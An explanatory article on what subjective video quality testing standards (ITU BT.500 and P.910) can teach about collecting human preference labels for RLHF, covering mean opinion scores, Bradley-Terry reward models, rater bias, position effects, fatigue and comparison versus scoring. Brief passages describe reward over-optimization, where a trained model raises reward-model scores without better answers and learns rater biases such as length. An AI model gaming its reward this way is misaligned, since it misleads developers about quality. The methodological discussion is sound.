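# Lessons from subjective video quality testing for collecting AI preference labels

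## What do video quality tests and preference labelling have in common?

Subjective video quality testing means showing people video clips, asking them how good the picture looks and turning their answers into numbers. Engineers use it to compare ways of compressing, transmitting and displaying video. Preference labelling is much newer. A developer of a generative AI model shows people two of the model's outputs, asks which is better, and trains the model towards the kind of output that people pick. Both methods put a number on a quality that no instrument measures directly, and both rely on raters, who tire, have habits and disagree with one another. Video engineers also call raters observers or subjects, and AI developers call them annotators or labellers. Broadcast engineers have had an international standard for video quality testing since 1974. How much of that standard could help AI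 developers depends first on how similar the two tasks are.

### From clips to a mean opinion score

Engineers can measure a great deal about a video signal without asking viewers, but error in the signal is different from damage that viewers notice. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large error in a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the original, even though hardly anybody would see the change. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency that sets standards for broadcasting and telecommunications. Its *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) says that human ratings have to supplement instrument measurements because instruments may not capture everything about how a system performs.

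A test begins with source clips, recordings of the best quality that the television standard allows. The engineer passes each clip through the systems under study. Each setting tested, such as one codec (a program that compresses and restores video) at one bit rate, is a test condition. The rater watches processed clips, each produced by putting one source clip through one test condition. The untouched source clip serves as the reference, and it must be free of defects or the results become unstable.

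A rating is the score that one rater gives one processed clip, commonly on a scale from 1 for bad to 5 for excellent. Whether the rater sees the clip alone, with its reference or against a rival depends on the design of the test. The average over all raters is the mean opinion score, or MOS. If u_ijk is the score that rater i gives to condition j applied to source clip k, and there are N raters, then

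MOS_jk = (u_1jk + u_2jk + … + u_Njk) / N

Suppose an engineer processes five source clips under eight conditions, producing 40 processed clips. The usual minimum in the ITU's BT.500 is 15 raters, so the test yields 600 ratings. Each processed clip's MOS averages 15 ratings, and each condition's average across the five clips uses 75. The source clips need to differ because a codec that works well on footage of a newsreader can fail on a football crowd. Where content matters in this way, the ITU asks for at least four clips, half of them definitely demanding and half moderately so.

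Engineers use the MOS to estimate the mean score that a very large panel would give, so ITU requires a 95% confidence interval with every mean score.

Engineers also use human ratings to test the accuracy of objective metrics, which are programs that predict a panel's score from the video itself. They write these programs because panels are slow and expensive. The Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG), an open forum that ITU experts started at a meeting in Turin in 1997, runs trials of these metrics with independent laboratories and passes the results to ITU.

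### BT.500 and P.910

ITU publishes its standards as numbered recommendations. Its radiocommunication sector, ITU-R, first issued BT.500 in 1974 and has revised it fifteen times, most recently as BT.500-15 in May 2023. Its three parts cover the general requirements of a test, the recommended rating methods, and particular image formats and applications. Much of it is meant to help laboratories run sessions and process data in the same way, so that they can compare and exchange results more easily.

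The second standard, P.910, is ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2026). It comes from the telecommunication standardization sector, ITU-T, and covers multimedia and television tests in which people watch or listen without interacting. The best date found for the first edition is 1996, from the software company Fora Soft.

Pinson recounts in *History of ITU-T Rec. P.910 and P.913* (2025) that both standards were obsolete by 2014, because their test methods had not been updated as digital monitors and mobile devices replaced cathode-ray televisions. ITU put experimental methods for the new screens into a separate recommendation, P.913, rather than adding them to P.910, partly out of concern that voting members would block less mature methods. Once experts trusted the newer methods, the study group merged P.913 into P.910, along with P.911, which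 covered audiovisual tests. In *Proposed deletion of Recommendations ITU-T P.911 and P.913*, Onoe (2023) then gave member states until 1 February 2024 to object to the deletions. P.910 now suits most modern video systems and offers many options, while BT.500 still focuses on broadcasters, who work with much higher bit rates.

The merged edition of P.910, from October 2023, lists pair comparison among its rating methods. The rater sees two clips and picks the better one, and AI developers ask their raters to make almost the same choice. ITU approved the current edition on 29 July 2026, but in August 2026 the text was still restricted to people with an account in ITU's members' document system. The October 2023 edition is free to download, so it is the latest that most outsiders can consult.

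### From preference labels to a trained model

A language model that has only been trained on large amounts of internet text just continues the text it is given. If the text is a question about the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the methods that turn such a model into a usable assistant. First, the developer trains the model on questions with good answers so that it learns to answer. Next, the developer collects preference labels and fits a reward model to them. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

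The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI reused for ChatGPT with small changes in data collection. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as raters. A rater ranked four to nine outputs for one prompt at a time. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, six for four outputs and 36 for nine, so the roughly 33,000 training prompts must have given between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. That count overstates the evidence, because pairs from the same ranking are closely related. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate, the reward model trained on them overfitted in a single pass, meaning it learned the examples too closely to do well on new ones. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved the problem.

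To get from choices to scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *RENEW* (2026) traces RLHF on pairwise choices to Christiano and colleagues (2017), who trained agents in Atari games on people's choices between stretches of play. The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and takes the probability that A beats B to be p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(s), and dividing top and bottom by exp(s_A) gives the form in which RLHF uses it:

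P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises a response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes none of the predictions. A reward score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, whereas a 4 on a video rating scale at least has a verbal label. The formula also assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale of quality, which Lambert calls a useful approximation.

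The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. For each preference label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the chosen output scores 1 higher than the other, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. Where raters may call a tie, a tie can count as half a win for each output.

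In the third step nobody rates anything. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on 31,000 prompts without human labels. They also subtracted a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from its starting point:

reward = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_start(y | x))

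Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the reward model's score, π and π_start are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model assign to the answer, and β is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments. If the algorithm optimizes the scores too hard, they keep rising after the answers have stopped improving.

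Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, so it depends on the labels just as much. RLHF is now one of several training stages. For tasks such as mathematics and code, developers increasingly train on answers that a program can check, and AI models now supply many of the preference labels that people used to give. But according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

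### Labels that train a model and labels that rank models

Developers also collect preference labels to find out which of several finished models is best, without using the labels to change any of them. They calculate a win rate from the labels, which is the share of comparisons in which labellers preferred one model's output to another's.

Ouyang and colleagues collected preference labels both to train their models and to evaluate them. For the evaluation, they used prompts from customers whose prompts were not used in training, and counted how often raters preferred each model's output to that of a fixed baseline. In a direct comparison, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85 ± 3% of the time. Raters also scored single outputs from 1 to 7, much as a video panel would. The researchers told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling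 for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so pooling the two sets of labels would mix answers to different questions.

A public version of the same exercise is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models.

Evaluation of this kind is close to a video test. The model takes the place of the test condition and the prompt takes the place of the source clip, and the developer wants one number per model with a known error. Training labels fit the pattern less neatly, though most of the parts still have a counterpart:

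| Video test | Preference labelling |
|---|---|
| Source clip | Prompt |
| Test condition, such as a codec at one bit rate | Model, or version of a model |
| Processed clip | Output |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | Choice between two outputs |
| MOS | Win rate in evaluation; reward score in training |
| Objective metric that predicts the MOS | Reward model |
| Reference | Usually none |

### Many ratings on few items, or few on many

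The empty place in the last row matters a good deal. A video engineer has the undamaged original and asks how much of it survived. There is no original of the short story about a bear at the beach that Ouyang and colleagues give as a typical prompt, and two good answers to it may have nothing in common. The rater has to work out what the user wanted, often from one line of text, and may get it wrong. (Video loses its reference too once a model generates the clip, a case that ITU and VQEG have begun to work on.)

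The two jobs also differ in how they distribute ratings. In the video test above, 600 ratings went to 40 clips, 15 on each. A developer collecting training labels would more likely spread 600 judgements over several hundred pairs, with one or a few on each, and then collect many thousands more. A broadcast engineer only needs a trustworthy score for each condition in the test. The developer has little interest in any particular pair, because the reward model has to score outputs that no rater has seen. For that, it needs examples from as wide a range of prompts as the budget allows. The model pools what it learns from similar pairs, so a wrong label on one of them does limited harm.

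However, pooling only helps against errors that go in different directions. If raters consistently favour longer answers, or answers with more lists and headings, a hundred thousand labels will contain the same bias as a hundred. Lambert lists both among the known biases in preference data. In video testing, a consistently biased panel produces a misleading MOS, which may lead an engineer to choose a poor codec. In RLHF, the reward model learns to give higher scores for features the raters favour, such as length, and the third step then trains the language model to write longer answers.

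## Which controls of a standard test session matter for labelling?

Collecting more ratings does not reduce an error that the whole panel shares, so broadcast engineers try to prevent such errors. Much of BT.500 is a list of precautions against them. Some concern lighting and screens and matter little for comparing chatbot answers. Others are needed because raters get tired, need practice or misunderstand the task, as an AI developer's raters also do.

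### A BT.500 session, step by step

The laboratory first tests the raters' sharpness of vision with a letter or ring chart and their colour vision with dotted plates. A rater who cannot see fine detail may score a blurred clip too high. ITU also excludes anyone who has worked on the system under test closely enough to know its weak points.

A standard session also controls the room and the screen. ITU's laboratory conditions call for dim light, dark matte walls and a peak luminance (the brightness of pure white) between 70 and 250 candelas per square metre, with the surface behind the screen at about 15% of the peak. Stray light washes out the dark parts of a picture and can hide damage there. Many consumer televisions also sharpen the picture and smooth its motion. ITU tells laboratories to switch this processing off, because otherwise viewers score the television along with the codec.

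Raters then sit at a set distance. One of the two distances that ITU offers is the point at which neighbouring pixels are a sixtieth of a degree apart, roughly the finest detail that normal eyesight can make out. For a high-definition picture of height H with 1,080 rows of pixels, that gives

distance = (H / 1080) / tan(1/60°) ≈ 3.2 H

A 4K picture has twice as many rows as an HD one, so the viewing distance halves to 1.6 times the picture height. Raters who sit much further back miss fine damage, and if raters choose their own seats, some of the variation in scores comes from where they sit.

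The instructions explain the method, the kinds of damage to expect, the scale and the timing, so that all raters answer the same question. Training clips then show the range of quality in the test. Without them, a rater may give a mediocre early clip a 1 and have no lower score left for worse ones. The training clips use different footage from the test, of similar difficulty, so that raters don't get extra practice on the test clips.

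The first session opens with about five more warm-up clips, and each later session with about three. Raters score them, but the laboratory discards the scores because opinions take a few clips to settle. The real clips come in random order. If the lowest bit rate always came last, the panel's tiredness would affect its score. ITU also wants the order of the test conditions balanced from session to session, and suggests repeating some clips to check whether raters are consistent. Each session lasts no more than half an hour.

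### Laboratories and cafeterias

Following all of this takes a dedicated room. Pinson, Janowski and colleagues (2012) examined how much the room affects scores in *The Influence of Subjects and Environment on Audiovisual Subjective Tests*. Six laboratories in the United States, France, Poland and Germany showed raters the same 60 ten-second clips with sound and asked for one score from 1 to 5 for picture and sound together. They ran the test ten times in total, with 9 to 34 raters each time. Six runs took place in controlled rooms, including a sound isolation chamber. The other four took place in public, with two in cafeterias, one on a sunny patio and one in a hallway. The screens ranged from a 7-inch tablet to a 42-inch professional display.

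For each pair of runs, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two sets of mean opinion scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that one run's scores could be predicted exactly from the other's by rescaling and shifting them. The correlations ranged from 0.93 to 0.99. Among the six runs with at least 24 raters, two of which took place in public, every correlation was at least 0.96. All the values of 0.93 involved a run in a cafeteria that closed unexpectedly after only nine people had taken part.

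The number of raters mattered most, followed by differences of opinion between individuals. Lighting, background noise, wall colour, viewing distance, monitor calibration and native language had effects too small to detect amid the variation between raters. Scores were noisier in public places, where it took about 22 raters to tell apart as many pairs of clips as 15 could in a laboratory. Pinson and colleagues recommend at least 24 raters in a laboratory and, by extrapolation, 35 in public. The surroundings or the device may also have shifted the scores overall. Scores from a tablet run in a cafeteria averaged 0.47 higher than those from a run in a black-walled laboratory, although the two sets correlated at 0.96.

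This is good evidence against spending much on wall paint, but the clips ranged from awful to excellent, and viewers can see differences that large even in a noisy cafeteria. Correlations fall when the clips are closer in quality. Pinson and colleagues also changed many features of the surroundings at once, so it is hard to rule out an effect from any single one.

The procedure stayed nearly the same across runs. Every run had instructions, training clips and a random order, so the study gives no reason to drop any of these. If anything, it suggests that understanding the task matters more than seeing the clips perfectly. The researchers excluded only one rater, who had scored how well made the programmes were instead of how well the system reproduced them. His scores correlated with the panel's at 0.09, while those of two colour-blind raters in another run correlated at 0.77 and 0.83.

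### P.910 on home computers

When raters work at home, the experimenter cannot check their screens or how far away they sit. Naderi and Cutler (2022), in *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment*, adapted P.910 for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and replaced the laboratory's instruments with short tests. Raters resize an on-screen picture of a credit card to match a real one, so that the software can calculate the size of a pixel. They find the gaps in broken rings as an eyesight test. They count faint shapes on grey squares to check that the screen and room light are suitable, and compare slightly blurred pictures to check whether they are sitting too close or too far away. The browser downloads each clip in full before playing it, so that a slow connection cannot make it stutter. Naderi and Cutler recommend sessions of less than 15 minutes and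 repeat the training clips every hour.

They then repeated two VQEG laboratory tests, one of them five times with new raters. The online scores correlated with the laboratory scores at 0.952 per clip and 0.964 per test condition, on average, and the five repeats correlated with one another at 0.971. The absolute scores agreed less closely. In the five repeats, the online and laboratory scores for a condition typically differed by about 0.65 of a point, or 0.26 after a linear adjustment.

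Naderi and Cutler also measured what individual controls contributed, by leaving one out or by comparing raters who passed a check with raters who failed it:

| Control | Correlation with laboratory scores, control in place or passed | Control left out or failed |
|---|---|---|
| Display calibration, with its brightness check | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Brightness check alone | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Viewing distance check | 0.93 | 0.83 |
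| Eyesight test, among raters who passed the other checks | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Each row comes from a separate comparison, so only the two figures within a row can be compared. People who fail a brightness check may also be careless, in which case better lighting would not have improved their scores. The group that failed was also small, with 17 ratings per clip against 104. But single runs with about 21 ratings per clip still averaged 0.95, so group size explains only part of the gap. These effects are larger than the Pinson study would suggest, probably because high-definition clips contain more fine detail to miss and because homes differ more than six supervised sites do.

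A more serious problem, found later, is that some online raters work through a remote desktop, software that shows one computer's screen on another and recompresses the video on the way. Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, found that these raters' scores differed significantly from other raters' in 86% of the blur conditions and 56% of the frame-freezing conditions. Of the 1,834 Mechanical Turk raters they followed for six months, 68% had used a remote desktop at least once, compared with 3% of 3,180 raters on Prolific, a rival platform. Anyone who collects preference labels for generated video from online raters should check for remote desktops, because they may add the same kinds of fault that the raters are supposed to look for.

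### The same controls for text

For text, the labelling tool's layout matters more than the screen, because a rater can read an answer as well on a dim laptop as on a studio monitor. If the tool shows raw formatting symbols where the finished product shows a table, raters will mark down answers that users would have liked. If a long answer runs past the bottom of its box, some raters will judge only the beginning. The tool should show both outputs in full, formatted as users will see them.

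In labelling, the closest equivalent to an eyesight test is a test of whether the rater can follow the content. Native language did not matter in the Pinson study, but the researchers warn that it would in a test of comprehension, and comparing two written answers is a test of comprehension. A rater who cannot read Python, for example, cannot see a bug in it. Even a well-qualified rater often cannot tell that an answer cites a nonexistent book unless the tool and the schedule allow a quick search. Without a search, the rater may even favour the answer because of the invented citation.

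Time needs more attention in text labelling than in video testing. Naderi and Cutler's player makes raters watch every clip to the end before they can vote, whereas a rater of text can read two opening paragraphs and vote. Raters are more tempted to do this when the outputs are long, especially if the developer pays per label. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list time pressure, wording and presentation order among the influences that can shape a label when the rater has no firm preference. They accept that raters often have a firm preference, particularly when one response is clearly better.

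Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, measured how the wording of the question affects raters' choices. Raters compared pairs of short routes in a simple game in which a vehicle gains and loses points as it crosses a grid. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" and another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second group's choices followed the points scored on each route more closely. The difference was small but statistically significant, even with only nine raters per group. A third wording, which asked which path reflected better decision-making, had no significant effect. Labels collected with different wordings may therefore measure slightly different things, and a developer who changes the wording partway through should keep the two batches separate until a check shows that they match.

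Some interfaces also ask raters to explain their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 raters chose the better of two AI responses and then justified the choice on a new page. Four times per rater, that page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Raters did not notice in 91% of these 200 cases, and some wrote reasons that fitted only the swapped text. A written reason is therefore weak evidence that the rater chose carefully. The original choices were not necessarily arbitrary, since the new page no longer showed the two responses side by side and many pairs were probably close (raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance). Tools that ask for a reason should at least keep both responses in view.

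### Left and right

Most preference labels come from comparing two outputs side by side, and people can favour a position without knowing it. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave position as a reason.

AI judges have the same weakness. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent model and 53% for the least consistent. These rates do not apply to people, but a developer can test human raters the same way by showing them a few hundred pairs twice, some days apart, with the sides swapped.

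The remedy is to choose the sides at random for every pair. To see what this achieves, add a bonus b for the left-hand side to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(left beats right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_left − s_right + b)))

Suppose b is 0.4, so that raters pick the left of two equally good responses 60% of the time. A developer who always puts the new model on the left will then measure a 60% win rate for a model that is no better than the old one. Randomizing the sides returns the win rate to 50%. The position effect then only slightly lowers the win rate of a better response. A response that leads by 1 wins 72.4% of the time, instead of the 73.1% it would win without the effect. Storing the side with each label lets the developer estimate b later.

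*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) collected preferences about self-driving cars with a survey that avoided the words "left", "right", "first" and "second" to limit order bias. That removes a cue, but one output still has to appear on the left, so the sides still need shuffling. The prompts also need shuffling, separately for each rater, so that the same ones don't always come late in the session, when raters are tired.

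### How long raters stay reliable

The best recent record of raters over a long job concerns sentiment labels, which are simpler than preferences. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. The students worked through seven batches of 500. The researchers measured agreement with a kappa statistic, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

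kappa = (observed agreement − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five possible labels, that means two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. Two of the three students also increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, seemingly without thinking much about each tweet.

Tiredness is the obvious explanation, but the batches also differed in timing. The students finished the early batches within days of one another but spread the last one over the final month of the semester. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within the same minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Their standards may have drifted apart between sittings, or students working at the same time may have sat together and talked, which the tool could not prevent even though it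 hid their labels from one another.

Labelling speed was a poor warning sign of the drop in agreement. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but most of that speed-up came before agreement dropped, and quick labels were no more disputed than slow ones. A developer who watches only for raters who click too fast could miss a similar decline. Repeating a few items in every session, as the ITU suggests for video, would be more likely to reveal it.

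For preference labels, *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour when raters chose between two responses, by 0.06 on a five-point scale and by 0.03 in the paper's new format. Quality fell in all three formats, but with five raters per format, their ranking could easily be due to chance. Choosing between two responses took 45 seconds per pair on average. At that pace, ITU's half-hour limit allows 40 pairs, and five warm-up pairs use up an eighth of them. Few labelling teams will stop work every half hour, but a break and a new random order take little effort to add. Before adopting the warm-up, a team can check how often the first five labels of a shift agree with repeat labels. If they agree as often as later labels do, there is no need to discard them.

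### Does training improve judgement?

BT.500 training shows raters the range of damage and the scale, and leaves the scoring to them. AI developers often also correct their raters. In *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026), for example, 20 graduate-level raters scored AI-generated videos of robots and human hands handling objects. They rated each video from 1 to 5 for physical realism and again for how well it followed the task instruction. Before this, they completed four rounds of 100 practice videos each. After each round, reviewers compared the scores with the written criteria and gave feedback on disagreements.

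| Agreement between two raters | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | 32.8% | 39.0% | 38.3% | 52.9% |
| Within one point | 76.2% | 78.1% | 81.2% | 92.1% |
| Average difference in points | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

Two people picking scores at random, with each score equally likely, would match 20% of the time and come within one point 52% of the time. The raters' agreement started well above those levels and finished much higher. Most of the gain in exact agreement came in the last round, so a developer who had stopped after three rounds would have seen little improvement. But the gain may not all be due to training, because there was no untrained group for comparison and agreement would also have risen if the videos in the fourth batch were easier.

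More importantly, Ma and colleagues compared the raters with one another, not with a known right answer. Raters who learn that reviewers question extreme scores can agree more often just by giving more 3s. But many of the criteria here concern visible facts, such as whether a gripper changes shape or the bottle ends up on the pad. When two raters disagree about such a fact, one of them has usually missed something, and feedback can teach people where to look. The training plausibly improved these raters' judgement, but the agreement figures alone cannot prove it.

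In the vehicle game, training raters to follow a rule more closely did not always make their labels more useful. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained one group of ten raters to prefer the route with more points, and another to prefer the route with fewer departures from the best possible play. Both groups followed their rule much more closely than untrained raters did. Compared with reward models trained on untrained raters' labels, those trained on the second group's labels led to good play more often, and those trained on the first group's labels led to it less often. The researchers attribute the first group's result to the points rule itself, because labels that follow it can leave the underlying rewards ambiguous. When raters taught the rule about best play moved to a new game, the rule no longer had a measurable effect on their choices, and they reported more trouble concentrating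 than those with the simpler rule.

The criteria for judging open-ended text are often vague. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "emotionally supportive". Such a rater can pass every consistency test. Training can get all raters to use one meaning, which helps if the developer has good grounds for choosing it, but removes the evidence if the aim was to find out what users mean by "helpful".

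A developer can check for real improvement by including practice items with known answers (gold questions), such as a response with a planted factual error, and seeing whether accuracy on them rises along with agreement. Matters of taste, such as which of two poems is better, have no known answer. For those, it is safer to use the milder BT.500 kind of training, which explains the task, shows the range of outputs, and leaves the choice to the rater.

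## Should a rater score one output or compare two?

An experimenter can ask raters to score one item at a time or compare two, and video engineers have standard procedures for both. The ITU does not recommend any of its methods over the rest, and warns against putting too much weight on a single one. AI developers mostly ask for comparisons, which *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes as a key instrument for training and evaluating language models.

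### Four procedures

In a single-stimulus test, which P.910 calls absolute category rating, the screen typically shows grey for 3 seconds, a clip for 10 seconds, and grey again for 10 seconds while the rater votes. Raters score each clip as 5 (excellent), 4 (good), 3 (fair), 2 (poor) or 1 (bad). At 23 seconds per clip, a half-hour session fits at most 78 clips. A clip's score can depend on when it is shown, so ITU also offers a version that shows every clip three times in different orders, discards the first round of scores and averages the other two. This version takes 45 seconds per clip.

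With the double-stimulus impairment scale (DSIS), a rater grades the damage in a processed video. The rater watches the reference for 10 seconds, a grey screen for 3 seconds and the processed version for 10 seconds, then has 5 to 11 seconds to vote. A 5 means any damage is imperceptible, and a 4 means the rater notices it but doesn't mind. Grades 3 to 1 mean the damage annoys the rater, from slightly to very much.

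Raters know which clip is the reference. For very small impairments or moving pictures, the laboratory may show both clips twice before the vote, which takes about a minute. The laboratory also presents the untouched reference as if it were a processed clip, which shows how often raters report damage that isn't there.

In the double-stimulus continuous quality-scale method (DSCQS), the rater again sees the reference and a processed version, but in a hidden order, and scores both. A rater working alone can switch between them until satisfied. A group sees the pair at least once before voting and again while voting. Raters mark a vertical line divided into five equal parts, labelled from excellent to bad, and the laboratory converts each mark to a number from 0 to 100. Only the difference between the two scores counts, so if a rater gives the reference 82 and the processed clip 67, the result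 is 15. ITU warns against reading the separate scores as "good" or "fair", which it says newcomers often do. It considers DSCQS especially useful when a test cannot cover the full range of quality.

In a pair comparison, the rater compares two clips, and neither has to be the reference. The clips can run one after the other on a single screen or together on two matched screens. The rater can either pick the better clip or grade the difference on ITU's comparison scale, which runs from −3 for "much worse" through 0 for "the same" to +3 for "much better". An RLHF preference label is normally a pair comparison without a reference.

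### Why a rater's leniency cancels

Some raters give high scores to everything. To see when this matters, write rater i's score for clip A as

u_iA = q_A + b_i + e_iA

where q_A is the clip's quality, b_i is the rater's steady bias (positive for a lenient rater) and e_iA is random error. In DSCQS the same rater scores the reference, and subtracting gives

u_i,ref − u_iA = (q_ref − q_A) + (e_i,ref − e_iA)

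The bias b_i appears in both scores, so it cancels in their difference. It also cancels in a pair comparison. The rater picks A over B when q_A + b_i + e_iA is greater than q_B + b_i + e_iB, so the choice depends only on q_A − q_B and random error. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of choosing A.

A single score includes the rater's bias. This does limited harm in a laboratory where every rater scores every clip, because the panel's average bias shifts all the clips' scores equally. It does more harm in labelling projects, which usually divide the outputs among many raters. Suppose an answer that deserves a 4 goes to a rater who scores one point too low, and an answer that deserves a 3 goes to a rater who scores one point too high. The better answer gets a 3 and the worse one gets a 4. Either rater would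 probably have ranked them correctly if shown both.

Subtracting one score from another leaves two random errors in the result instead of one. If leniency has variance σ_b² across raters and each score has error variance σ_e², single scores have variance σ_b² + σ_e² across raters, and DSCQS differences have variance 2σ_e². The difference is therefore more precise only when σ_b² > σ_e², meaning that raters differ more in leniency than a typical rater's scores vary by chance. In practice, seeing both clips may also reduce the errors.

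Comparing two outputs cancels a rater's bias only if the bias affects both equally. If a rater adds a point to every long answer, that point remains when a long answer is compared with a short one. Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use, which affects DSCQS differences and grades of preference strength, but not a simple choice of the better output. A simple choice also avoids arguments about what a grade such as "fair" means. *Subjective Annotation for a Frame Interpolation Benchmark using Artefact Amplification* (2020) lists differing interpretations of the scale among the drawbacks of single scores, and also notes that neighbouring grades are rarely the same distance apart.

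### Accuracy per hour of rater time

We can't work out from the algebra how long each kind of judgement takes or how large its errors are. Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk (2012), in *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment*, measured both using ten photographs, each in six processed versions: three levels of compression and three of sharpening. Seventeen raters scored images, either singly or together with the reference. Eleven others compared pairs, either by choosing the better image or by marking how much better it was. Everyone did each test three times, on different days.

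The researchers measured sensitivity by dividing the gap between two versions' average scores by the spread of the individual scores. Simple choices between two versions were significantly more sensitive than both scoring methods. Neither showing the reference nor asking how much better the winner was made a detectable difference.

Mantiuk and colleagues also estimated how many repetitions each method needs for an 80% chance of detecting a typical small difference, in this case between medium and heavy compression. One repetition means that one rater judges all six versions of one photograph. Dividing by their figures for the number of repetitions that fit into half an hour gives the total rater time:

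| Method | Repetitions needed | Repetitions per half hour | Rater time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 66 | 32 | 62 minutes |
| Scores for reference and test image | 36 | 17 | 64 minutes |
| Choice between two | 29 | 63 | 14 minutes |
| Choice with strength | 48 | 40 | 36 minutes |

Some of the fourfold saving comes from how the tests were set up. The scoring tests showed each photograph for a fixed 3 seconds, whereas raters choosing between two could answer at once. A sorting program also used each rater's earlier choices to decide which pair to show next, and skipped pairs whose answer it could infer. The saving should be smaller for video and text, because two 10-second clips or two long answers take about twice as long to take in as one, while most people can compare two photographs at a glance. The researchers add that single scores may become more effective when the differences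 are larger.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested a wider range of judgements. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 online workers, and randomly assigned each worker either to estimate a number for each item or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then turned the estimates into choices by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher estimate.

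| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
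| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The times are medians for a whole task. The search results and taglines have no right answer, so their error rate is the share of answers that disagreed with one another.

Scores can be less informative than choices, even though anyone can turn two scores into a choice. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that this is possible because scores and choices can have different kinds of random error. The workers in these tasks made fewer mistakes when they compared directly, so they were probably not scoring each item in their heads and then subtracting.

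A lower error rate does not guarantee a better final estimate, however, because a choice gives one bit of information and a score gives more. Shah and colleagues show that for d items, n scores and error variance σ², the lowest achievable squared error per item is dσ²/n. For n comparisons with error variance τ², it lies between two multiples of dτ²/n. The multiples depend on how far apart the items are relative to the comparison error. With enough answers, the better method therefore depends on the noise and not on the number of items.

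Their data fit this. With five workers per method, comparisons had about half the squared error of scores for city distances, 0.168 against 0.330. For spelling mistakes, where both methods were about equally noisy, scores had very slightly less error, 0.350 against 0.358. Shah and colleagues advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

Of these tasks, judging taglines for originality, clarity and relevance is the most like preference labelling. Comparing two taglines instead of scoring one hardly reduced disagreement, but it took 27% less time. A developer should probably expect a similar gain for text, not the large gain found for city distances.

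In video, the choice of method can change an engineering decision. Gutiérrez and Brunnström's report on VQEG's December 2025 meeting describes a presentation by Jingwen Zhu, which showed that pair comparison works better than single scores for choosing how to encode live sport. Zhu, Chen and colleagues had already published an experiment on the same question, *Video Quality Assessment for Resolution Cross-Over in Live Sports* (2025). A streaming service stores each match at several resolutions. On a slow connection, a 1080p picture looks better than a 4K one because the 4K version spreads the limited data over more pixels. The service needs to know the bit rate at which 4K starts to look better.

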